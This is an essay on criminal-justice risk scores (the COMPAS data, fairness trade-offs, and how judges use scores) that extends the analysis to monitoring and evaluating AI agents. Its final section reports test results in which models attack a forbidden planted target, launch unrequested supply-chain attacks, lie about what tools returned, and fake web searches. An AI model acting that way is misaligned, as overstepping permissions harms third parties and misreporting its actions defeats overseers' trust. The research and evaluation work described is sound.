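In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Barenstein plotted the defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment and found that the data set was faulty. The court records stopped on April 1, 2016, so nobody assessed after April 1, 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. Of the people assessed after that 2014 date, ProPublica had dropped those with no new arrest but kept 998 who had one. Removing these 998 lowered the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

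| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Predictive value of a flag | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

The false positive rate did not change because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and the mistake had added only reoffenders. The false negative rate hardly changed because COMPAS had flagged the 998 extra reoffenders about as often as the others. ProPublica's main finding still holds. Northpointe had used the same files without noticing the mistake, and its figures do change. With the mistake corrected, 48% of flagged people overall did not reoffend, compared with 39% in the original data.

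The correction also makes COMPAS look less useful as a yes-or-no test. COMPAS classified about 65% of people correctly in the original data and 66% in the corrected data. By Barenstein's counts, predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 55% of the time in the original data and 64% in the corrected data. Researchers who use the original files without correcting them get the wrong base rates.

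### Why the standards conflict

Chouldechova showed that no tool, from Northpointe or anyone else, can have both equal predictive values and equal error rates across groups whose base rates differ, unless it makes no false positives.

Take a group of people of whom a share *p* reoffend. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders the tool flags, FPR is the false positive rate, and PPV is the predictive value of a flag. The argument has three steps:

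- Correct flags make up TPR × p of the whole group.
- Wrong flags make up FPR × (1 − p) of the whole group.
- The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. If PPV is 0.7, for example, there are three wrong flags for every seven correct ones.

Dividing the wrong flags by the correct ones and setting the result equal to that ratio gives FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p) = (1 − PPV)/PPV. Rearranged, this is:

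FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and a TPR of 0.6 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 50% reoffend. The tool flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders, and since 70% of the people it flags are reoffenders, it also flags about 129 of the 500 others, or 26%. In the second group, 30% reoffend. The tool flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and about 77 of the 700 others, or 11%. The tool finds the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and a flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either, but people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

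The same formula shows how much of the COMPAS gap comes from base rates. If COMPAS had flagged Black reoffenders only as often as white ones, with the same predictive value as for white defendants, the 51% reoffending rate among Black defendants in ProPublica's data would still have produced a false positive rate of about 38% for them, against 23% for white defendants. The actual rate was 45%, mainly because COMPAS flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones.

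Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups (*x*), and the same average score for reoffenders in both groups (*y*). Scores run from 0 to 1. In a calibrated tool, a group's average score equals its base rate, *p*, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which simplifies to (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y). If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the equation can hold for both only when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means the tool never makes a mistake.

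So all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to any method of assigning risk, including a judge's own opinion.

Later work has ruled out other combinations of fairness criteria. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that when base rates differ, a tool can flag the same share of each group and have equal error rates across groups only if it flags people at random. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) argues that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a system is fair. A tool could pass every test on an auditor's list and still fail one that the auditor had left out.

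### Choosing which errors to accept

Because a score can't meet every standard at once, it matters what happens to the people it flags. Chouldechova worked out the effect of a simple rule that gives flagged people the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the two penalties were a year apart, then using ProPublica's false positive rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not. If flagged people were sent on a training course instead, the same gap in false positive rates might do little harm.

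Chouldechova also examined ways to close the gap in false positive rates. One is to keep predictive values equal and miss more Black reoffenders, but COMPAS would then have to miss about 70% of them instead of 28%. At least in some cases, she prefers to let predictive values differ a little, for example by using a different cutoff for each group.

Another approach sets the cutoff by how bad each error is. If releasing someone who commits a crime is *k* times as bad as detaining someone who wouldn't have, detention is worthwhile when a person's risk is above 1/(1 + k). Chouldechova cites estimates of *k* from 2.6 to more than 15, which put the cutoff between about 28% and 6%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) tried several sets of weights on the COMPAS data, and one of them produced a cutoff of 15% and more detentions overall. Choosing the weights is a moral judgment, so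 people who agree on the facts about risk can still disagree about them.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that once the cost of detention is fixed, the rule that best balances crime prevented against people detained applies one cutoff to everybody. They then estimated what it would cost to depart from that rule. They built their own risk model from the records of 3,377 Broward defendants and had it detain 30% of them under different fairness requirements:

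| Requirement | Detainees below the single cutoff | Increase in violent crime by released people |
|---|---|---|
| Same detention rate for both races | 17% | 9% |
| Same false positive rate | 14% | 7% |
| Same detention rate among people with similar numbers of convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single cutoff has a drawback too, because it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people with no later arrest for violence, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones.

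Defenders of a single cutoff mainly argue that it holds everyone to the same standard, and that error rates are a poor test of this. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), by some of the same researchers, points out that a group's error rates depend on how its risks are spread above and below the cutoff. Two groups with the same average risk can therefore have different error rates if one has more people at the extremes. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues on philosophical grounds that unfairness means using the wrong cutoff for someone. On that view, a fair procedure needs calibrated scores, because a score that overstates one group's risk has the same effect as a lower cutoff for that group.

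Calibrated scores can still be unfair, as an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues shows. Imagine that 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and an official detains anyone with a risk above 30%. The official uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20%. Every score is calibrated and everyone faces the same cutoff, yet the official never detains a white defendant. An auditor could not distinguish this from honest scoring using only scores and outcomes, and would need to know what information the official had ignored.

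### Doubts about the arrest records

The explanation so far depends on the recorded base rates being accurate, but arrest records miss many crimes and partly reflect where police patrol. Chouldechova notes that American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. She adds that the fairness tests can also mislead if police catch one group more often than another.

Suppose that 40% of people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but police arrest three-quarters of the reoffenders in one and half in the other. The recorded reoffending rates would then be 30% and 20%. A tool whose predictions matched these rates on average would pass a calibration test against arrests, but it would score the first neighbourhood as 50% riskier than the second even though people in both reoffend at the same rate.

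In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) used causal methods on ProPublica's data to separate the racial bias already in the records from the bias that a model adds, and concluded that regression models such as COMPAS make the bias worse. They also reject the claim that making scores fairer reduces public safety. They argue that studies reporting such a loss measure it using rearrests, which exaggerate racial differences, and that a fairness constraint can correct some of that distortion.

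This is a serious objection to the 7% and 9% figures, because that study measures the extra violent crimes by arrests. Arrest data are probably a better measure of violent crime than of drug possession, which police mostly find by looking for it. But a constraint that appears to reduce accuracy may not lead to more crime. It is harder to prove that a constraint brings predictions closer to actual offending, because any test needs a record of offending and, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge, reliable data exist only on arrests.

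Police attention can also affect the score itself. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports that Black defendants in the COMPAS data had, on average, 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, but 2.9 times the false positive rate for violence (14.2% against 4.9%). The paper uses this to illustrate its theory that extra surveillance raises false positives disproportionately, and does not claim to have shown the cause.

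Ordinary people don't seem to separate fairness from accuracy as sharply as the formal standards do. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States about automated decisions on health insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. Participants tended to see unfair results as inaccurate, and in three of the four settings they preferred a human decision-maker. A human can consider facts that a questionnaire omits, but Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem also applies to human judgments of risk.

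### When the assessed party is an AI system

The theorem applies whenever someone estimates risk in two categories with different base rates, and the categories need not be racial groups, or even involve people. Extending it to AI systems is an inference, but the arithmetic is the same when the categories are two kinds of task or two developers' models.

Suppose the wholesale company adds a monitor that estimates the chance that each of its agent's payments is wrong. The monitor gives only two scores, 2% and 30%, and both are perfectly calibrated. A clerk checks every payment scored 30%, and the rest go through. Foreign invoices are harder to read, so more of them get the high score.

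| | 1,000 domestic payments | 1,000 foreign payments |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 2% | 900 | 500 |
| Scored 30% | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong payments | 48 | 160 |
| Wrong payments that go through unchecked | 18 (38%) | 10 (6%) |
| Correct payments that wait for a check | 70 of 952 (7%) | 350 of 840 (42%) |

The monitor applies the same standard to every payment, but it misses a far larger share of the errors in the safer category. Among suppliers with correct invoices, foreign ones have their payments delayed six times as often as domestic ones.

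The same would happen if an evaluator set one pass mark for two developers' agents. If the developer with the better record submitted mostly low-risk agents, its few dangerous ones would be more likely to pass than a newcomer's, as in the domestic column, and the newcomer's safe agents would be more likely to fail. If the evaluator reported only that 98% of the agents that pass are safe, the report would be correct for both developers but would not show either difference in error rates.

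This may not be unfair to the AI system. An invoice category has no claim to equal treatment, and neither does a current language model, at least on Alexander and Simon's view that such models are not persons. A company can therefore set a stricter cutoff for foreign or large payments without the legal and moral objections that a separate cutoff for each race would raise. It also has a better chance of escaping the conflict, because it can test software repeatedly and perhaps get closer to perfect prediction. Developers have a stake, since they lose business when their agent is failed needlessly, but other people affected by the agent's mistakes have the strongest claims.

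### Who is harmed by misplaced trust

In the COMPAS dispute, false positives harmed defendants, who might be jailed needlessly, and false negatives harmed the victims of later crimes. ProPublica's tables divide the defendants by race but contain nothing about victims. With an AI agent, a false positive is an unnecessary restriction, which wastes its owner's time and delays the people waiting for its work. A false negative is misplaced trust in a dangerous agent, whose victims may be suppliers, loan applicants, tenants or patients. Most of them had no say in giving the agent autonomy and may not know that an agent was involved.

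Some evidence from automated decisions about people suggests that such errors can affect some groups more than others. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report equivalent results for COMPAS and mortgage lending. Bosri and colleagues cite research in which a technique for protecting the privacy of training data reduced a model's performance more for minority groups than for others. These findings concern models that score or classify people, and an agent that pays invoices or books appointments may fail differently. The risk of uneven harm still seems real for agents, for two reasons.

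A low overall error rate can mask a high error rate for a small group. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 payments, of which 9,500 go to large suppliers with a 1% error rate and 500 go to sole traders with a 10% error rate. The overall rate is 1.45%, so the agent would meet a 2% limit, but sole traders would receive 5% of the payments and about a third of the errors.

The record of errors may also be incomplete, as arrest records are. A large supplier has an accounts department that notices an underpayment and complains, while a sole trader may not notice for months. If large suppliers reported 90% of errors and sole traders 30%, true error rates of 1% and 10% would be recorded as 0.9% and 3%, and a tenfold difference would look about threefold. An agent can therefore look safer than it is for the people least able to complain.

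The clerk's Friday sample could correct for this because it doesn't depend on complaints, but it would need to include enough payments to sole traders. A random 100 of the 10,000 payments would include about five to sole traders, with a 59% chance that none of those five contained an error. If the clerk instead read 50 payments to each kind of supplier, about five of those to sole traders would contain errors.

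## How judges and parole boards use risk scores

Ray Dolan's parole board can give his risk score as much or as little weight as it likes. Most American judges who see a score have the same freedom. Tests of a tool's accuracy don't measure what the official does with the score.

### What an algorithm might gain

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), by Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, gives the best-known estimate of what officials could gain from better prediction. The researchers used records of New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 to train a model that predicted who would fail to appear in court, the only risk state law then allowed judges to consider when setting bail. The records showed whether defendants would appear only if judges had released them, a problem known as selective labels. The researchers used differences in leniency between judges to work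 around this problem, then simulated jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk.

If the model's predictions had guided decisions about whom to jail, failures to appear would have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more failures to appear. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed court.

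In this simulation the algorithm replaces the judge. No American court works that way, so the 24.7% is an estimate of what better ranking could achieve if everyone followed it.

### Kentucky's bail law

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. In June 2011 a new state law, HB 463, required judges to consider the score. The law also recommended against money bail, a sum defendants must put up to leave jail, for anyone at low or moderate risk, which then meant 13 points or fewer out of 24.

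Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, The Intercept (2020) reported, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the site. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

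The number of people who got out changed even less, partly because some of those released without bail would previously have paid it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that full compliance would have raised the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but the actual increase was four. Stevenson also found slightly more missed court dates and new arrests, so Kentucky did not get the improvement in accuracy that the New York simulation would suggest.

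### Recommendations as cover

Kentucky's law required judges to look at the risk score and recommended a decision based on it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) separates the effects of these two changes. Judges could already see a defendant's risk level before June 2011, and the method of calculating it stayed the same, so the new recommendation should have made no difference if judges only wanted information. Albright compared 142,089 cases on either side of the 14-point line, before and after the law, and found that lenient decisions rose by about half for the defendants whom the recommendation covered.

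Some judges may not have looked at the scores until the law required it, which would make that figure too high. Albright (2025), in a later version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimated that judges had used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law. With that correction, the recommendation alone raised lenient bail by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright also found that lenient bail rose by about 15 points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, even though a score gives a judge no new information about them.

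Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, a judge who followed the legislature's advice can share the responsibility. The data fit this account but do not show what the judges were thinking.

Before the law, about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants got lenient bail. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants, and the gap after the law was 9.3 points. If judges had applied the recommendation mechanically, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher risk scores on average.

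The uniform rule created a racial gap that had barely existed before, mostly because judges responded to it differently. When Albright allowed the response to vary by judge, the racial difference in the law's effect shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less. For every extra ten percentage points in the Black share of a judge's cases, the response was about four points smaller. Kentucky voters elect their judges, and Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political cover in racially mixed places. But the pattern weakens once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural, so it may partly reflect differences between urban and rural courts.

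Elections seem to change how judges use scores in the other direction. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing a competitive partisan election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct by released defendants.

### Sentencing in Virginia

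Virginia's courts began using risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes out of jail and prison, and to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. In both cases, the judge made the final decision.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) tested whether risk scores affected judges' sentencing. They compared people whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff, who were almost alike apart from the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders just inside the low-risk band were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just outside it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores therefore affected sentencing, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to custody got one.

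They then compared offenders covered by the reform with those who weren't, before and after it began. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, and total incarceration for nonviolent offenders did not change. If judges had been locking up the wrong people, this shift should have reduced crime. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

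Age explains part of the disappointing result. Young people reoffend more, so they score higher, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The reform made sentences for young defendants harsher relative to those for older ones, though by much less than the scores implied:

| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | What happened | With full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | 4 points higher | 15 points higher |
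| Length of sentence | 12% longer | 53% longer |

Judges who depart from a score in this way may know that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend and still think he deserves a shorter sentence, so the departure is not necessarily a prediction error. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that earlier research probably overstated judges' mistakes, and therefore the benefit of a better tool. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), adds that strict adherence to the scores would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

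The scores for sex offenders had the opposite of their intended effect. Average sentences fell, even though the rules only allowed judges to lengthen sentences for high scorers. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges who were lenient if the person reoffended, which is similar to Albright's explanation for Kentucky. Judges they interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends harms them far more than holding someone who wouldn't have.

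Virginia's judges also differed widely from one another. *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*, found "highly variable" use of the scores in the state's sentencing data, and a survey of the judges found them divided over whether risk assessment belongs in sentencing.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The studies of Kentucky and Virginia have to separate the effect of the scores from everything else that changed at the time. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by randomizing which cases came with a score.

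The county used the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine facts about a defendant, such as age and earlier convictions. It gives separate scores for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for violence. In the trial, the judge at a defendant's first hearing saw the assessment in about half of roughly 1,900 cases and decided the rest without it.

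Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported the first results in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023). The assessment had little overall effect on the judges' decisions or the defendants' behaviour. It may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, but Imai and colleagues present these findings only as suggestive.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, including members of the same team, found that the tool's recommendations did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. They also found that following the recommendations without a judge would generally have produced worse decisions, in particular by imposing cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble.

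### Good and bad overrides

The Wisconsin result seems to contradict the New York simulation, and it is also hard to reconcile with the most detailed study of judges' overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the country to adopt a pretrial score. Cases reached its judges roughly at random. For each judge, Angelova and colleagues estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants, and compared this with the actual amount.

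Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than a coin toss. The 10% who beat the algorithm were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, and in a survey they put more weight on a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances. The judges who did worse than it put more weight on demographics such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk people after a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

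The two groups of judges overrode the score at similar rates, at similar points on the scale and for similar-looking defendants. A court that disciplined the judges with the most overrides would therefore punish good judgment about as often as bad.

The studies reach different conclusions about whether judges or algorithms do better, for at least two reasons. First, the New York and mid-Atlantic studies held the release rate fixed, so they tested only whether the algorithm ranked defendants better than judges did. The Wisconsin analysis tested the tool's recommendations, including its cutoff between release and bail, and a tool can rank people well and still recommend too much bail. Second, the Wisconsin trial was small enough to miss a modest improvement in the judges' decisions.

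The studies also differ on what judges are trying to do. Stevenson and Doleac think that some apparent errors are really mercy towards young defendants. Angelova and colleagues reply, in effect, that the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct when deciding bail. They also find that their results hold for defendants of different ages. Both groups could be right, since judges may consider blame at sentencing but not when deciding bail. But Stevenson and Doleac expect reluctance to jail teenagers to affect bail decisions too, regardless of the law.

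### Parole boards

Parole boards have more time than bail judges, and predicting future crime is a larger part of their job, so risk scores might help them more. The evidence on parole boards is thinner than the evidence on bail judges, but somewhat more favourable to the scores.

The criminologist Richard Berk used machine learning to build forecasts for Pennsylvania's parole board, which sorted prisoners by whether they were likely to have a new arrest for a violent crime, a new arrest for a nonviolent crime, or no new arrest. His *An impact assessment of machine learning risk forecasts on parole board decisions and recidivism* (2017) compared cases that had forecasts with cases that had reached the board without them, for reasons Berk considered close to random. The forecasts did not change the share of prisoners released, but they seemed to change which prisoners were released, and on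 balance the evidence pointed to fewer new arrests for both violent and nonviolent crime.

As in Virginia, the scores changed decisions about individuals without changing the total, but in Pennsylvania rearrests also fell. One possible reason for the difference is that Virginia's judges were also weighing blame. Another is that the Pennsylvania forecasts distinguished violent from nonviolent reoffending, which matters a great deal to a parole board. Berk was also evaluating his own tool, which may have biased the results in its favor, and his evidence on rearrests comes from a weaker design than his evidence on release decisions.

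In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (2022), Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus used an algorithm to evaluate the decisions of New York's parole board, rather than studying a board that used forecasts. They trained it on people released from 2012 to 2015 to predict arrests within three years, then ranked prisoners by predicted risk. They conservatively estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate, while also removing racial disparities in release.

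Unlike bail data, Laqueur and Copus's data included many people who were refused release but left later anyway, when their sentences ran out. They could therefore check whether the model's predictions held for people the board had considered unfit. If Ray's board refused him and he went home two years later, his record after release would give some evidence about whether the refusal had been necessary. That evidence would be imperfect, because he would be older by then and no longer under supervision.

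The estimate is still a simulation, and the New York board does not decide on risk alone. By law, it must also consider whether a release would make the crime seem less serious. The board may have kept some low-risk people in prison for that reason, and a prediction model cannot show whether those decisions were right.

*How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole* reports on a paper survey of ten open questions, answered by 31 formerly incarcerated people. Respondents said that commissioners held stereotypes about how a "rehabilitated" person should speak, behave and present their education, and that the board might see someone who did not fit as manipulative and refuse parole. They also struggled with psychological concepts that the board expected them to discuss but that were foreign to their own culture.

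The respondents wanted tools to document what they had done in prison in a form the board would believe, to explain the board's concepts in familiar terms, and to reduce the work families do to help someone meet parole conditions. They did not ask for better predictions or for an end to the system. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through organisations that help people after release. But the answers point to a problem the accuracy studies omit. The person being assessed also has information, and may have no effective way of getting it to the board.

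### A secret formula in court

The secrecy of the COMPAS weights was a central issue in *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited this among other reasons for sentencing him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

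Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because he could not check its accuracy, it described groups rather than him as an individual, and it took account of his sex.

The court rejected the appeal. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers that went into the questionnaire, many of which came from his own record, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. But the court barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can safely live in the community.

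The court also required any report that includes a COMPAS score to carry written warnings that the company keeps the weights secret, that the score relies on group data and can't identify a particular high-risk person, that some studies have raised questions about its treatment of minorities, and that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

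These warnings are accurate, but they don't tell a judge how unfair a score may be to minorities or in which cases to discount it. One judge might ignore the score after reading the warnings, and another might treat them as boilerplate. That seems likely given how much judges in Kentucky and Virginia differed without any warnings, though it is an inference from those studies and not a finding about Wisconsin. A judge's assurance that the score made no difference is also almost impossible to check afterwards.

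### When the developer decides

A judge who sets bail did not build the scoring tool or choose its cutoffs, and earns nothing from letting the defendant go. An AI developer, by contrast, builds the system, writes or chooses the tests, sets the threshold that counts as too dangerous, and decides whether to release the system. Nobody seems to have measured how developers respond to their own test results as carefully as Albright studied judges, so what follows is an inference from the courtroom studies.

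AI developers and judges probably have opposite incentives. A judge gets the blame when a released defendant commits a crime, while few people hear about a detained defendant who would have caused no trouble, so judges with discretion tend to be stricter than a lenient recommendation. A developer earns money by releasing a system and loses it by waiting, and other people bear part of the harm if the system misbehaves. Discretion would therefore tend to make developers more lenient than their own thresholds, although companies have sometimes held systems back after tests.

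A threshold can also protect decision-makers from blame, as the recommendation seems to have done for judges in Kentucky. A company whose system passed a test can point to the result when something goes wrong. But Kentucky's recommendation came from the legislature, whereas a developer that writes its own test creates its own protection. The developer can also move the threshold after seeing a result, while Kentucky judges could not move the 14-point line.

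Outside checks could reduce these problems, and companies and governments promised several in 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within an AI company. Anthropic committed to having them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month, the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord, described in the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), is voluntary. Illinois's SB 315 would instead write audits into law.

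These arrangements are too new to judge. In early October 2026, the promises of embedded evaluators were less than a month old, and there was no evidence yet of how often an evaluator would disagree with a company or what would happen when one did. President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026) that he had chosen Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

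To learn whether a test influences releases, outside auditors need to see each result together with the decision that followed and the reasons for it. An auditor who had checked only whether Kentucky's judges received the scores would probably have reported that the law was working, even as its effect faded.

Suppose the vendor of the invoice agent sets a pass mark of 98% before testing a new version on 2,000 invoices. The version gets 58 wrong and scores 97.1%. The release manager approves it anyway, because 25 of the errors involve a currency that no customer uses. This override may be a good one, since the manager knows something that the score leaves out, as the best judges in the mid-Atlantic city did. If the vendor records the score, the pass mark, the decision, the reason and the manager's name, an outside reviewer can add six months later how the version performed in use.

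One such entry would show little. After a few years, the reviewer might find that the vendor had to withdraw six of the 20 versions it released below the pass mark, but only four of the 60 that passed. That would suggest that the managers' reasons were mostly poor. If the withdrawal rates were about the same, the pass mark might be too strict, or the managers might be good at recognizing harmless errors. The reviewer could not tell these cases apart from the number of overrides alone, just as that number did not set the skilled judges apart from the others.

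The log would also have a selective labels problem wherever managers held back a version that had passed. The vendor could reduce this problem by running the rejected version on later invoices without letting it pay anyone.

A record of overrides is also of little use if they have no consequences. Stevenson and Doleac argue that risk assessment is unlikely to carry out reform effectively without a meaningful penalty for departing from a score's recommendation. For AI releases, the equivalent would be a reviewer who can publish the overrides, require an explanation from the board of directors, or delay the next release until the company has answered for the last one.

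## Predicting an AI system's conduct from tests and past use

Ray Dolan's risk score is based on the records of thousands of people who left prison before him. No comparable set of records exists for an AI model. The most similar cases are the model's own predecessors, and there may be only a handful. Burgess compared 3,000 parolees in 1928, while a recent study of OpenAI's GPT-5 series covered four models.

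Developers predict a model's conduct from tests before release, replays of past tasks, logs of real use, and the behaviour of earlier models. The best check on these predictions is their calibration, meaning how closely the predicted rate of misconduct matches the rate that followed. The AUC, which measures how well a score ranks cases, is little help because a developer usually has only one model to decide about.

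### Tests before release

In a behaviour test, testers put a model in a chosen situation many times and count how often it misbehaves. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026, describes several. In one, an agent tries to solve extremely hard hacking problems, and the testers plant an easier target nearby that the agent has no permission to attack. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra attacked it in none.

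Testers choose hard situations to provoke failures, so a 55% rate in the test does not mean 55% in ordinary use. The test might still show which of two models is safer, but a second test of much the same trait ranked them in the opposite order. The UK AI Security Institute ran models through simulated hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to be open by accident, and looked for supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%.

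| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a planted, forbidden target (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Unrequested supply-chain attack in simulation (UK AI Security Institute) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Harmful side effects in simulated office work (OpenAI) | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same office work, with the rules on asking for confirmation that users get by default | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The wording of a task can matter as much as the choice of model. In the results that OpenAI published with Astra, the institute's instructions at first did not mention the internet, and Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. After the testers ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The first rate, 12%, is well below 29.2%, probably because the institute counted different runs. Each rate applies only to one set of instructions, and a developer has to guess which set its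 customers' instructions will resemble.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked how well a common kind of test had predicted changes in real use. The test was OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases over three successive releases in the GPT-5 series, the rate of some kind of disallowed content in real use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The test predicted the direction in seven of them, about as often as a coin toss would. Three of the six misses concerned extremist content. The test had found no such failures in any of the models, while the real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 responses to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6.

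### Replaying past use

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, proposed a different test that uses ordinary conversations instead of hard ones. It has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of conversations that users had with the existing model, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a separate model grade the replies for 20 kinds of misconduct. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
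4. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The team settled its final forecast for GPT-5.4 in April 2026, after the model's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. This is less strict than a forecast made before release.

The replays predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases above. The forecast rates were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.75, and over 60 forecasts the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Individual forecasts could be much worse, as these examples for GPT-5.4 show:

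| Misconduct (per 100,000 responses) | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, was 21 times too low. Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, all of them too low, which is the dangerous direction for someone deciding on a release. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. They estimate that the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched, and say they have since fixed what they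 think was the main fault.

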